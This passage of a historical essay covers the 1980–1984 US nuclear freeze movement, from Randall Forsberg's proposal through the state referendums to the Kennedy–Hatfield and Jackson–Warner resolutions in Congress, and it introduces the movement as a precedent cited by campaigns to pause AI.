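# The nuclear freeze movement of 1980–1984 as a precedent for campaigns to pause AI

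## The arms race in 1979 and the proposal to freeze it

The nuclear freeze was an American mass movement of the early 1980s that asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Most of the public supported it by 1982, but it faded from view around the 1984 election without getting the agreement it wanted. People are discussing it again in late 2026 because some campaigners who want to halt the development of more powerful AI systems cite it as a model. It also inspired the call to halt and reverse the arms race that disarmament groups launched in July 2025, as the Arms Control Association noted in *Trump, Laureates Agree*.

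### Two unlike arsenals

By 1980 the two superpowers held at least 50,000 nuclear warheads between them, according to a pamphlet by the British campaigner Ken Coates, who expected them to build another 20,000 in the following decade. The Wilson Center reprinted the pamphlet in *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009). *The Nuclear Freeze*, a National Academies survey of the debate, gives a range consistent with his total, 20,000 to 30,000 warheads a side.

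The United States and the Soviet Union could both deliver warheads by land-based missile, submarine and bomber, but the Soviet Union relied more on large land-based missiles, while the United States had spread its warheads over submarines and bombers. SALT I, the 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, allowed the Soviet Union 2,348 missile launchers and the United States 1,710. The United States made up for the gap with its lead in fitting single missiles with several warheads, each with its own target.

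Parity therefore meant rough equality between forces that did not match item by item. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) wrote that the United States had more warheads and more accurate land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had more launchers, missiles that could lift heavier loads, more explosive power in its land-based force, and newer equipment. Whether the two forces were equal overall depended on which of these advantages one thought mattered, and Lowenthal and Freedman left that question open.

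### Why the next weapons looked worse

The size of the nuclear stockpiles alarmed people in 1979 less than the kind of weapon coming next. A "counterforce" weapon is meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be fired. Destroying a missile in a hardened underground silo requires an accurate warhead, and destroying a whole missile force requires a great many of them.

The planned American MX missile combined accuracy with multiple warheads. According to Coates, half the warheads of the existing Minuteman III would land within 350 metres of their target, and the designers of the MX hoped for 100 metres. Each MX would carry ten warheads of 350 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 12). Two hundred of them would carry 2,000 warheads, while the Soviet Union had some 1,400 land-based missiles. If a planner assigned two warheads to each silo to be safe, each MX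 could destroy five silos. If those silos held missiles with several warheads of their own, the side that fired first would gain a large advantage. Soviet missiles with multiple warheads already posed much the same threat to American silos.

A government that fears such an attack can plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report one, before the enemy warheads land. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war. *The Nuclear Freeze* (Feiveson and von Hippel, 1983) quoted a 1980 report in which President Carter called this possible Soviet response to American counterforce weapons "the most potentially destabilizing and dangerous response option". The vast scale of the MX was also easy to picture. The arms-control writer Herbert Scoville estimated that its bases in Utah and Nevada would need some 10,000 miles of heavy-duty road, and reported cost estimates as high as $100 billion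 for the whole system.

The same worry was more urgent in Europe. From 1976 the Soviet Union replaced its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, accurate and carried three warheads. On 12 December 1979 the NATO governments offered talks on limiting the SS-20 and decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles from 1983 if the talks failed. The Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?* traces the huge European peace movement of the following years to this decision and to the fear that a "limited" nuclear war on European soil had become plausible.

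In June 1979 Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which capped each side at 2,250 launchers and restricted some improvements to weapons. The treaty was already in difficulty in the Senate, partly over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration of the treaty. The Senate never took it up again, though both governments continued to more or less observe its terms.

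### What the Call asked for

Randall Forsberg, an American living in Stockholm, came to the subject by accident in 1968, when she took a typing job at a new peace research institute and, by her own account, could not believe what she was typing. By 1979 she was studying for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and giving talks to peace groups. She thought SALT II was a weak treaty because it limited the next generation of weapons without eliminating any of them. She explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987) that she became convinced arms control needed a public movement behind it because opposition from the right could defeat even this treaty. Ronald Reagan had not yet won the presidency, and she later insisted that the freeze would also have happened under a re-elected Carter.

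Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980, published by her Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies and three religious or pacifist groups. It calls on both countries to stop the arms race and, specifically, to adopt "a mutual freeze", under which neither would test, produce or deploy any more nuclear weapons, or any more missiles or new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. It calls this an essential and verifiable first step towards a lower risk of war and smaller arsenals. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a conservative attack on the idea, reprinted the passage in full.

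Forsberg filled in the details in the Call and in an article for *Scientific American* in November 1982. Put together, they come to this:

| | What would stop | What could go on |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Making uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons | Running enough reactors, under safeguards, to replace decaying tritium |
| Warheads | Testing, fabrication and assembly | Upkeep of existing warheads |
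| Missiles | Testing, production and deployment of all nuclear missiles | Repair, and replacement by the same type |
| Aircraft | New types, and extra aircraft, designed mainly for nuclear use | Existing bombers, with new parts |
| Submarines | Nothing | One-for-one replacement, carrying existing missiles |
| Aircraft and cruise missiles with both nuclear and conventional uses | Several options, from a ban on nuclear versions to limits on the warheads alone | Conventional versions |
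| Non-nuclear defences | Nothing beyond the 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems | Air defence and anti-submarine warfare |

The bans on testing, production and deployment would each serve a different purpose. Engineers could not develop new warheads or missiles that anyone would trust without testing them, so the ban on testing would end the competition in quality. A ban on missile tests would also slowly erode each side's confidence that its existing missiles could carry out a precise first strike, but they would remain good enough to retaliate against a city. The ban on production would prevent either side from stockpiling weapons to deploy as soon as the agreement collapsed. SALT had already limited deployment, because satellites can count launchers.

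Randall Forsberg wanted the freeze to cover everything at once for two reasons. If an agreement stopped only one missile, designers and money would move to others that the treaty still permitted. A complete freeze would also be easier to verify, because any sign of production would be evidence of cheating, whereas under a partial freeze inspectors would have to work out whether a given factory was making the permitted number of the permitted model. *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, the *Scientific American* article, says that satellites and on-site inspection can verify the agreement only if the freeze is complete.

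Forsberg made the freeze bilateral for political reasons. In December 1979 she spoke for ten minutes to some 600 people at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an anti-nuclear coalition. Its member groups' demands ranged from cancelling a single weapon to total disarmament, and the main groups were already promoting a unilateral moratorium on American production and deployment. Forsberg told them that unilateral demands put people off and that neither small demands nor utopian ones excited them. She recalled saying that if they made their moratorium bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She had previously paired the freeze with an end to military intervention abroad, but she dropped that demand. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she described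 the goal she had been looking for as "simple, effective and bilateral".

She also said that people despair when they hear only about the effects of nuclear war, and that presenting the danger together with a concrete first step gives them something to work for.

### Earlier freezes

The idea was not new. In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower and the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin exchanged letters that raised a cutoff of nuclear material for weapons. In 1964 the Johnson administration formally proposed freezing the number and characteristics of both countries' offensive and defensive strategic delivery vehicles. The Soviet government refused, saying this would freeze it into inferiority. In 1970 the Senate urged the president to propose that both countries suspend further development of all strategic nuclear weapons. SALT I and SALT II can fairly be called partial freezes.

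Forsberg's version was broader than these earlier proposals, covering short-range weapons, warhead factories and nuclear material as well as the long-range systems that governments usually bargained over. The more important difference was its timing. The Soviet Union was behind in 1964, and its objection that year shows why a freeze is hard to sell to a party that thinks itself behind. Forsberg argued that by 1980 neither side was behind, so both could stop without loss. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* made the same argument from "essential equality". Without parity, the proposal would lose most of its strategic appeal for Americans, and its opponents directly attacked the claim that parity existed.

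### The objections and the replies

The Heritage Foundation denied that the United States and the Soviet Union were at parity. It counted three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least nineteen Soviet ones, though both totals include upgrades and the Soviet list includes several versions of the same missile. On this view, a freeze would stop the American programmes meant to close the gap. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) listed the MX, the Trident II missile, the B-1 and Stealth bombers, cruise missiles and further Trident submarines. It was wrong to include the submarines, because Forsberg's version of the freeze allowed them to be replaced. Critics added that in Europe the Soviet Union had some 600 intermediate-range missiles that could reach American allies, and NATO had nothing comparable.

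This rested on a scenario known as the "window of vulnerability", in which a surprise Soviet attack would destroy America's land-based missiles. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but their weapons were not accurate enough to hit hardened military targets. He could respond only by destroying Soviet cities, and would lose American ones in return. Knowing this, Washington would give way in a crisis before either side fired. Freeze supporters answered that no Soviet leader would risk the country on the hope that an American president would not retaliate with the thousands of warheads that had survived at sea and in the air. They pointed to the American lead in warheads, bombers and cruise missiles, and to each side's ability to destroy the other's cities many times over. The campaign's national executive committee, in a statement printed in the Texas Observer (1982), called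 parity a "historic and unprecedented opportunity" to stop without either side gaining much. Lowenthal and Freedman judged the vulnerability question to be partly one of perception. That seems right, and it means that counting missiles could not settle the argument.

The better argument against the freeze came from critics who accepted parity. Equal forces can be dangerous if both are vulnerable. A freeze would keep the big multiple-warhead missiles that threatened silos and forbid the replacements that might survive an attack. The Call did not restrict air defences or anti-submarine warfare, so Soviet engineers could keep improving both while American bombers and submarine missiles could not be improved. Supporters replied that the last B-52 bombers, delivered in 1960–62, could serve into the 1990s and beyond with new parts, that jamming could keep pace with air defences, and that no threat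 to American submarines was in sight. Those are good answers for about ten years. Freeze leaders said that maintaining old forces was no real problem for five to ten years and manageable for twenty to thirty, but they were relying on later reductions that the proposal did not guarantee.

Verification divided people who otherwise agreed about arms control. Monitors could watch deployment by satellite and readily observe full missile tests. Component tests and production were harder to see, especially production of small weapons and of aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. The Reagan administration maintained that even very intrusive inspection would give little confidence in a ban on making warheads. Supporters of the freeze argued that the Soviet plants for nuclear material were large and already under American surveillance, that the International Atomic Energy Agency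 had working methods for checking power reactors, and that a weapon needs trained crews, support equipment and a chain of command as well as a factory. They expected any violations that inspectors missed to be too small to matter. A hundred hidden warheads, for example, would add at most 0.5 per cent to an arsenal of 20,000 or more, and nobody could have tested a new design.

That reply works for warheads and fissile material but less well for dual-purpose aircraft and cruise missiles, for which supporters made several suggestions without settling on an answer. The SALT negotiators had argued at length over whether a single Soviet aircraft, the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. Analysts who had defended SALT as verifiable feared that a freeze would multiply such disputes, and that neither government would admit the inspectors a freeze needed.

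The remaining strategic objection was that a freeze would remove the threat of new American weapons, and with it Moscow's reason to negotiate cuts. The Heritage Foundation thought the Soviets were unlikely to trade superior systems for inferior ones, and the administration said its building programme gave them a reason to talk. Critics of that view called such weapons "bargaining chips" that wasted money or made reductions harder, and the freeze campaign predicted that the American build-up would prompt a Soviet one. Neither side had much evidence in 1982. The Soviets had promised to cut launchers under SALT II, which suggests that negotiated reductions did not need a freeze first, but the Senate had not ratified the treaty. In May 1982 Brezhnev said he was ready to freeze the number of strategic weapons as soon as talks began, and in October 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a comprehensive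 freeze at the United Nations. Supporters took this as a sign that a freeze was negotiable, while the administration dismissed it as propaganda.

Many arms-control specialists had a more practical objection. They argued that a comprehensive freeze would take years to negotiate while the arms race continued, and would draw effort away from SALT II, which was already negotiated and awaiting ratification. The physicist Harold Lewis compared the freeze to giving a cancer patient laetrile, a quack remedy, which he considered harmless unless the patient relied on it. Supporters replied that SALT II and the test-ban talks had already settled many of the elements, and that a total ban needs fewer definitions than a partial one. Others shared the specialists' doubts but endorsed the freeze anyway to push Reagan into negotiating. So from early on, "freeze" referred to both a treaty proposal and a form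 of political pressure, and people could support it as pressure without believing in the treaty.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a proposal. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with everything else. News coverage is what editors print and broadcast, and mobilisation is the action supporters take.

The freeze shows that public support, media coverage, mobilisation and salience can diverge widely. Wittner reports that polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour, virtually the same as in 1982. Forsberg remembered "dead silence" from the national media through 1980 and 1981, then a burst of coverage early in 1982, and Wittner describes a rapid falling-off after 1983. More than 2.3 million people signed the campaign's petitions, about one American in a hundred, while Forsberg put the number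 collecting the signatures at perhaps 20,000 or 30,000, or at most about one American in 8,000. Salience is the hardest of the four to see from outside. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, Forsberg recalled places that voted in November 1980 both for a local freeze measure and for Reagan. Those voters supported the freeze, but it evidently did not decide whom they wanted as president.

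## From town ballots to the national vote of November 1982

Forsberg and another peace activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a four-year plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace organisations, then the major interest groups, then the general public through a large education programme, and only then take the freeze into electoral politics. But according to Wittner, enthusiasts in western Massachusetts "jumped the gun" and put a freeze question on the ballot in November 1980, seven months after the Call came out.

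### Three senate districts in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts campaign was led by Randy Kehler of the Traprock Peace Center, a Quaker who had served 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft. He seems to have come to the idea of a freeze independently of Forsberg. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* traces his interest to an amendment that Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, offered during the 1979 SALT II debate, for a US–Soviet freeze on deploying strategic weapons. Kehler started organising in January 1980, three months before Forsberg published the Call. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* also treats the two efforts as separate at first.

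Over nine months volunteers collected more than 12,000 signatures, many of them at supermarkets and shopping centres, and ran house meetings, film showings and school talks. Voters in three state senate districts then decided whether to instruct their state senator to support a resolution. The resolution would ask the president to propose to the Soviet Union a mutual halt to testing, production and deployment, and ask Congress to move the money to civilian use. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1980* returns for the question, added up across the three districts, come to this:

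| Senate district | Yes | No | Left blank | Communities in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Hampshire | 41,190 | 22,665 | 7,885 | 26 of 27 |
| Berkshire | 33,319 | 22,783 | 12,874 | 30 of 32 |
| Hampden | 20,570 | 20,195 | 13,408 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 95,079 | 65,643 | 34,167 | 57 of 62 |

Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, gives the yes vote as 59 per cent, which matches the returns for people who answered the question. More than one voter in six left it blank, so the yes votes came to just under half of all ballots cast. Wittner counts 59 of the 62 towns in favour, but the official count is 57. In the Commonwealth of Massachusetts figures for the Hampden district, Springfield voted no by 178 votes and Wilbraham by 36. Early returns that put both narrowly in favour would explain Wittner's count, but that is only a guess.

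Maar's figure of 30 out of 33 covers only the communities that Reagan carried in the presidential election on the same day. The figure is plausible, because Reagan led in 24 of Berkshire County's 32 communities, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1980 President General Election* returns, and 22 of those 24 backed the freeze, according to the Commonwealth's count for the district. Cortright writes that the districts themselves went for Reagan, but at least one did not. Carter won Berkshire County, which had the same 32 communities as the Berkshire district, by 29,458 votes to 27,063.

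At least 12 of the 55 people who voted in tiny Mount Washington must have chosen both Reagan and the freeze, since 33 chose Reagan and 34 chose the freeze. Town totals cannot normally show that the same people voted for both.

### A national campaign with a narrow aim

In March 1981 activists met at Georgetown University in Washington to set up a national campaign, but disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted a freeze for its own sake. Others, including Forsberg, hoped that winning it would open the way to a wider challenge to American military policy and the hostility between the superpowers. Some in this second group wanted the campaign to teach people how the arms race was connected to intervention in the Third World, at the risk of losing supporters who disliked left-wing criticism of the military.

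The conference chose the narrow aim and adopted a four-phase strategy close to the earlier plan: show that the idea could win, build public support, press policymakers and start a national debate, and make the freeze national policy. Forsberg said she wanted the movement to be "very middle class", whatever her larger hopes.

The delegates made Kehler national coordinator. East Coast peace groups offered to house the campaign, but the organisers turned them down and opened the headquarters in St. Louis so that the campaign would not look like a project of the coastal left. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who later ran much of the California campaign, told Kehler, himself a 1960s activist, to "scrap the 1960s retreads" at their first meeting. The national office had few staff and mostly coordinated local groups, which could start wherever someone was willing to collect signatures.

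New England town meetings were an easy place to begin because they already brought voters together every March to settle local business. Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures in March 1981. A year later, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings passed them. Voters in Cornwall took up the freeze between agenda items on a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot.

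The opponents quoted in Macmillan's chapter mostly objected that a town meeting was the wrong place to discuss missiles. A retired army colonel thought it "pretty silly" for a town to advise the country on foreign policy, though he could see the appeal of the freeze. In Northfield, where the measure lost by one vote, an opponent called it presumptuous. Supporters answered that a petition was one of the few ways ordinary citizens could reach the federal government.

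### Spring 1982

Much of what Americans read and heard about nuclear war that spring came from outside the freeze campaign. Maar counts more than 100 books on nuclear fear published between 1980 and 1982. The most prominent was Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which had first appeared as three essays in the *New Yorker* and described in detail what a nuclear war would do. A *New York Times* reviewer thought it had compelled the country to confront the danger, which no other book had done in 37 years.

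Ground Zero Week followed from 18 to 25 April. Its organiser, Roger Molander, had worked on nuclear weapons at the National Security Council under Nixon, Ford and Carter, so he was hard to dismiss as a naive protester. People in 650 communities held talks, teach-ins, film showings and candlelight vigils. Molander said he wanted to educate the public about the effects of nuclear war rather than promote a particular treaty. But the week drew the audience the freeze campaign wanted, and two of its sponsors, the National Education Association and the National Council of Churches, also endorsed the freeze.

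Physicians for Social Responsibility, a once-dormant group that the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped to revive, distributed *The Last Epidemic*, a film about a nuclear explosion over the San Francisco area. Freeze volunteers in California showed it at schools, colleges and community groups while they collected signatures.

### Churches, unions and professional bodies

The Call had respectable backers from early on, including the former defence secretary Clark Clifford, the former CIA director William Colby and George Kennan, an architect of American Cold War policy. Hundreds of national organisations followed, many of which had never taken a position on defence. Wittner's list includes the American Nurses Association, the American Association of School Administrators, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and the Young Women's Christian Association. Twenty-five national unions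 endorsed the freeze, although organised labour had been fairly hawkish during the Cold War.

Forsberg and Sommaripa had planned to win over the interest groups first and the public afterwards. But the AFL-CIO, the main labour federation, followed public opinion, endorsing a freeze only in October 1983, almost a year after the state votes.

Wittner writes that every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze, including the United Methodists, Presbyterians, Episcopalians, Lutherans and the Synagogue Council of America. Evangelicals were divided. The preacher Billy Graham spoke in favour of the freeze, while Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, bought full-page newspaper advertisements in March 1982 attacking "freezeniks" and "unilateral disarmers". Falwell's followers may not have agreed with him, since a Gallup poll found that evangelicals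 favoured a freeze by more than three to one.

The Catholic bishops gave the movement its most influential religious support, though that support was more qualified than Wittner's list suggests. In 1981, twelve bishops in Texas condemned the neutron bomb, which was designed to kill by radiation while sparing property. In November 1982, 276 bishops met in Washington to debate the second draft of a national pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*; the final version appeared in 1983. They addressed the letter to American Catholics but also meant it to contribute to the public debate.

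The bishops condemned the arms race as dangerous, as a folly that did not provide security and as an act of aggression against the poor. They called for public resistance to talk of "winnable" nuclear wars and rejected the idea that a country could expect to survive a nuclear exchange or fight a long nuclear war. They accepted deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, only as a step towards disarmament, and thought it inadequate as a long-term basis for peace.

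The bishops also did not endorse the freeze by name. They wanted the two superpowers to agree at once to stop testing, producing and deploying "new nuclear weapon systems". Cortright, following Maar's book on the movement, calls this language identical to the Call's. It is very close, but the word "new" arguably leaves both countries free to keep building existing types, which Forsberg's version would have stopped. The conservative *National Catholic Register* still took the bishops' statement as an endorsement of a freeze and criticised them for it.

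Most of the Catholic criticism was about priorities. The Senate had narrowly defeated an anti-abortion measure in 1982, and conservatives feared that the bishops were giving up the fight against abortion to campaign about missiles. James Hitchcock, a contributing editor of the *Register*, pointed out that nuclear war had killed nobody since 1945, while abortions were happening every minute. The philosopher Michael Novak attacked the "war bishops" and sat on the board of a committee that held a counter-conference in October 1982. Archbishop Joseph Bernardin replied that opposition to abortion, poverty and nuclear weapons belonged together in a single defence of life "from womb to tomb". In the letter, the bishops condemned abortion and challenged peace activists who disagreed with the church about it. The Reagan administration had tried to discourage the bishops, but it could publicly claim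 to agree with their letter, partly because they had accepted deterrence for the time being.

### Central Park

On 12 June 1982 the movement gathered in New York for a march and rally. Established peace groups, including Mobilization for Survival and SANE (the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy), organised the event and chose the date to coincide with the United Nations' second special session on disarmament. Quaker, Catholic and civil rights organisations sponsored it alongside scientists, doctors and lawyers. The marchers went from the United Nations to the Great Lawn of Central Park, where Bruce Springsteen, Joan Baez and others performed. Forsberg told the crowd, "Until the arms race stops, we will not go home and be quiet."

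The rally's theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". The second half touched on a dispute that had continued within the coalition since the Georgetown conference. Many peace activists thought that the case against nuclear weapons and the case for spending on the poor were inseparable. Others thought that every extra demand lost votes. In California, polls suggested that a clause about moving nuclear funds to social programmes could lose nearly 10 per cent of the voters, so Willens had the campaign delete it from the ballot measure. The New York organisers kept the demand, which did them little harm because the Central Park rally did not have to win a vote.

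Estimates of the crowd run from 750,000 to a million:

- Macmillan's chapter gives three-quarters of a million, and uses the same number when it describes the press coverage.
- Wittner and Maar both write of nearly a million.
- International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* gives the whole range, citing books by the scholars Milton Katz and Robert Kleidman.
- Cortright's article has "an estimated one million" in the text and about 750,000 in a photograph's caption.

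None of the sources explains how anyone counted the crowd. The lower figure is safer, and Macmillan's chapter calls the rally, even at that size, the largest protest in American history up to then.

### Ten states vote

In the autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. Wisconsin voted on 14 September and the other nine states on 2 November. Wittner calls it the largest referendum on a single issue in the country's history, covering about a third of the electorate. That third must include everyone who could have voted on the question. About 18 million people did, and 60 per cent of them voted yes.

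None of these votes could bind the federal government, which alone could negotiate with the Soviet Union. Some of the measures were state laws, but they mainly required state officials to send a letter. Under the text in Ballotpedia's *Michigan Proposal E, Nuclear Weapons Freeze Communication Initiative (1982)*, two officers of the state legislature had to write to the president and other federal officials. According to the North Dakota Legislature's *Chapter 716* (1982), the governor had until 15 January 1983 to send a message to the president. New Jersey's secretary of state had 20 days to pass on the result, according to the ballot statement in Macmillan's *Documents 28.2 and 28.3 The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Nick and Jo Seidita, who started the California campaign after hearing about the Massachusetts vote, learned that they could not put a question of national policy on the state ballot,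 so a lawyer friend helped them turn it into an instruction to the governor to write to the president.

The votes could give politicians a count of the freeze's supporters among people who turned out to vote. Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015), which draws on interviews with freeze organisers, adds that a referendum gave new volunteers a task with clear steps. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982) reported CBS polling in which 55 per cent of newly elected House members favoured the freeze, against 49 per cent of incumbents, though this does not show that the freeze got them elected.

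The ten states voted on measures that differed in content. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1982* question was whether the government should "work vigorously to negotiate" a mutual nuclear moratorium and reduction, with appropriate verification. Wisconsin used nearly the same words. The Montana Secretary of State's *Statutory Ballot Issues 1906 Current* lists Montana's measure as a vote against putting MX missiles in the state. The text in Montana Legislative Services' *Montana Code Annotated 2001* (2001) also opposes further testing, development or deployment of nuclear weapons "by any nation", but does not mention negotiation or verification.

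| State | Yes (%) | What the measure covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 75.8 | Negotiating a mutual moratorium and reduction | Ballotpedia |
| Massachusetts | 73.7 | The same | Commonwealth of Massachusetts |
| New Jersey | 66.0 | Mutual freeze, with savings for human needs and tax cuts | Ballotpedia |
| Oregon | 61.6 | Mutual, verifiable freeze | Ballotpedia |
| Rhode Island | 58.7 | Mutual freeze on production and deployment, but not testing | Ballotpedia |
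| North Dakota | 58.4 | Mutual, verifiable end to production, testing and deployment | North Dakota Legislature |
| Montana | 57.4 | No MX in Montana, and no further weapons anywhere | Montana Secretary of State |
| Michigan | 56.6 | Mutual, verifiable freeze, with funds moved to civilian use | Ballotpedia |
| California | 52 | Mutual, verifiable freeze | Macmillan |
| Arizona | 45.1 | Letter urging a halt by both countries, and a "Peace Sunday" | Ballotpedia |

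The two highest results came from the two mildest questions. Someone who disliked Forsberg's proposal could still want the government to negotiate vigorously. Wording doesn't fully explain the results, since the states also differed in their politics, but it makes comparisons between them unreliable. It also complicates comparisons over time. In Berkshire County the yes vote rose from 59 per cent in 1980 to 69 per cent in 1982, but the 1982 question omitted the earlier demand for an immediate halt and the clause about moving money to civilian use.

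California had by far the most voters and the closest win. The campaign there needed just over 300,000 signatures and collected more than 700,000. Willens hired media consultants and direct-mail firms, and he added language to reassure voters that the United States would verify Soviet compliance. The campaign also faced the heaviest opposition, including Reagan administration officials on speaking tours and a television advertisement in which the actor Charlton Heston argued against the measure. The Oregon campaign had four paid staff and relied on volunteers, but its measure passed by a much wider margin, so money and professional methods were evidently not what the campaigns most needed.

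Arizona was the only state to vote no, by 331,985 to 273,146. The Christian Science Monitor took this as agreement with Reagan that a freeze would lock in American inferiority. That may be right, but the ballot title, as given in Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*, does not mention nuclear weapons. It describes an initiative requiring the governor to write "a specified communication" and making the last Sunday in May "Peace Sunday", so a voter who had not followed the campaign would have had little idea what the letter was about.

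The freeze won most local votes by wide margins. The District of Columbia, Philadelphia and Dade County, which includes Miami, approved it overwhelmingly. Only three of the 37 cities and counties rejected it, including the rural Arkansas counties of Izard and Stone.

### Why it spread so fast

In two years the freeze had gone from three senate districts to ten states. Maar and Cortright put much of this down to how Reagan and his officials talked. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told members of Congress that the United States might fire a nuclear weapon "for demonstrative purposes" if a conventional war broke out in Europe. Reagan told reporters he could imagine the two sides using tactical nuclear weapons against troops without it leading to all-out war. The administration also drew up plans for mass evacuation and urged people to build shelters. In September 1981 Gallup found that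 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30 per cent rated the chances as good or certain.

Some voters answered the officials directly. A 1982 local question in Weston, Massachusetts, opened with the statement that nuclear war is "not a survivable means" of settling conflicts. It passed by 3,542 to 1,143, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts returns.

The dates support this explanation for the movement's growth but not for its beginning. Kehler's campaign won before Reagan took office, and Carter made limited nuclear war part of official strategy in 1980. The jump in the town meetings from 16 to 159 came during Reagan's first full year as president. That was also the first year of the national campaign, and hundreds of thousands of Europeans were marching against the new missiles in the same months, so it is impossible to say how much of the jump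 was due to Reagan. But it is hard to believe that the movement would have grown as quickly under a president who sounded less relaxed about nuclear war.

The demand's simplicity helps explain why frightened people turned to this proposal rather than another. In a *Newsweek* poll in March 1982, 60 per cent favoured a freeze although 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign, so some people must have agreed as soon as the pollster described the idea. People could form an opinion without understanding missile accuracy, and because the freeze was bilateral, opponents who called it unilateral disarmament were plainly wrong. The simplicity had a drawback as well, because voters also cared about the dispute over parity. A *New York Times* and CBS poll found 72 per cent in favour, but the figures roughly reversed if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

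The campaign had only a handful of paid staff. It got its question on so many ballots because churches, doctors' groups and peace committees did the practical work, with the members, meeting rooms and mailing lists they already had. By mid-1982 the movement was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. Some of its leaders worried that public support was "a mile wide and an inch deep". The movement was stronger in the North and West than in the South, and Common Dreams describes its members as mostly white and more middle-class than the country as a whole.

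The freeze's organizers had planned to spend several more years deepening local support before going to Congress. But politicians could also see the polls and town-meeting results, and by March 1982 members of both chambers had taken up the freeze.

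## The freeze in Congress, 1982–1983

On 10 March 1982, Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate. Hatfield had proposed a freeze three years earlier, during the SALT II debate. Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Silvio Conte, a Republican, introduced the same text in the House. The Reagan administration had been slow to announce a proposal for strategic arms talks, and Lowenthal and Freedman observed that supporters of the freeze wanted to fill the gap.

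When Senators Kennedy and Hatfield took the freeze to Congress, they cut short the campaign organisers' local work. According to Cortright, Forsberg had not meant the Call as a legislative proposal. The campaign could hardly oppose the senators once they had acted, but members of Congress now controlled the resolution's wording, and the campaign had not yet shown that it could unseat anyone who weakened it.

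### Freeze first or reduce first

The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution was still recognisably Forsberg's proposal. It kept the Call's three bans, on testing, production and deployment, but its wording was weaker. Forsberg wanted the two countries to adopt a freeze, whereas the resolution called on them to "decide when and how to achieve" one. The resolution's word "immediate" described the goal of the negotiations, not the freeze. A president could therefore have complied for years just by holding talks. The sponsors also wanted special attention to destabilising weapons, and major reductions after the freeze.

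Reagan rejected the freeze resolution. At a press conference on 31 March he said that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", and he endorsed a rival resolution from Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican. They also proposed a "freeze", but only after both sides cut their forces to equal and much lower levels. Until then the United States could build the MX and send new missiles to Europe. "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked," Jackson argued. Kennedy called their plan "voodoo arms control" because it meant building more weapons in order to have fewer.

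The White House helped draft the Jackson–Warner text, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, and 61 senators sponsored it, compared with about 20 for Kennedy–Hatfield. Within a month of the freeze's arrival in Congress, most senators had sponsored a "freeze" that allowed all the weapons Forsberg wanted to stop. Lowenthal and Freedman thought Reagan's endorsement had changed the debate from whether to freeze to when. The disagreement over timing was real, because it depended on whether the United States and the Soviet Union were already at parity, but it was hard to explain to a voter who had heard only that a senator supported a freeze.

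On 9 June 1982 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 12–5 for a resolution that praised Reagan's plan for Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) and did not mention a freeze. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) called this a victory for the president. In September, however, a Judiciary subcommittee found the resolution to be an unconstitutional use of congressional power.

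By contrast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a resolution on 23 June calling for START to produce a mutual, verifiable freeze, followed by reductions, and for the United States to approve SALT II promptly if it could verify the treaty adequately. Lowenthal and Freedman give the vote as 28–8, while The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* gives it as 26–9. The newspaper also reported that seven Republicans had voted in favour and that no congressional body had approved a freeze before.

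### 204 to 202

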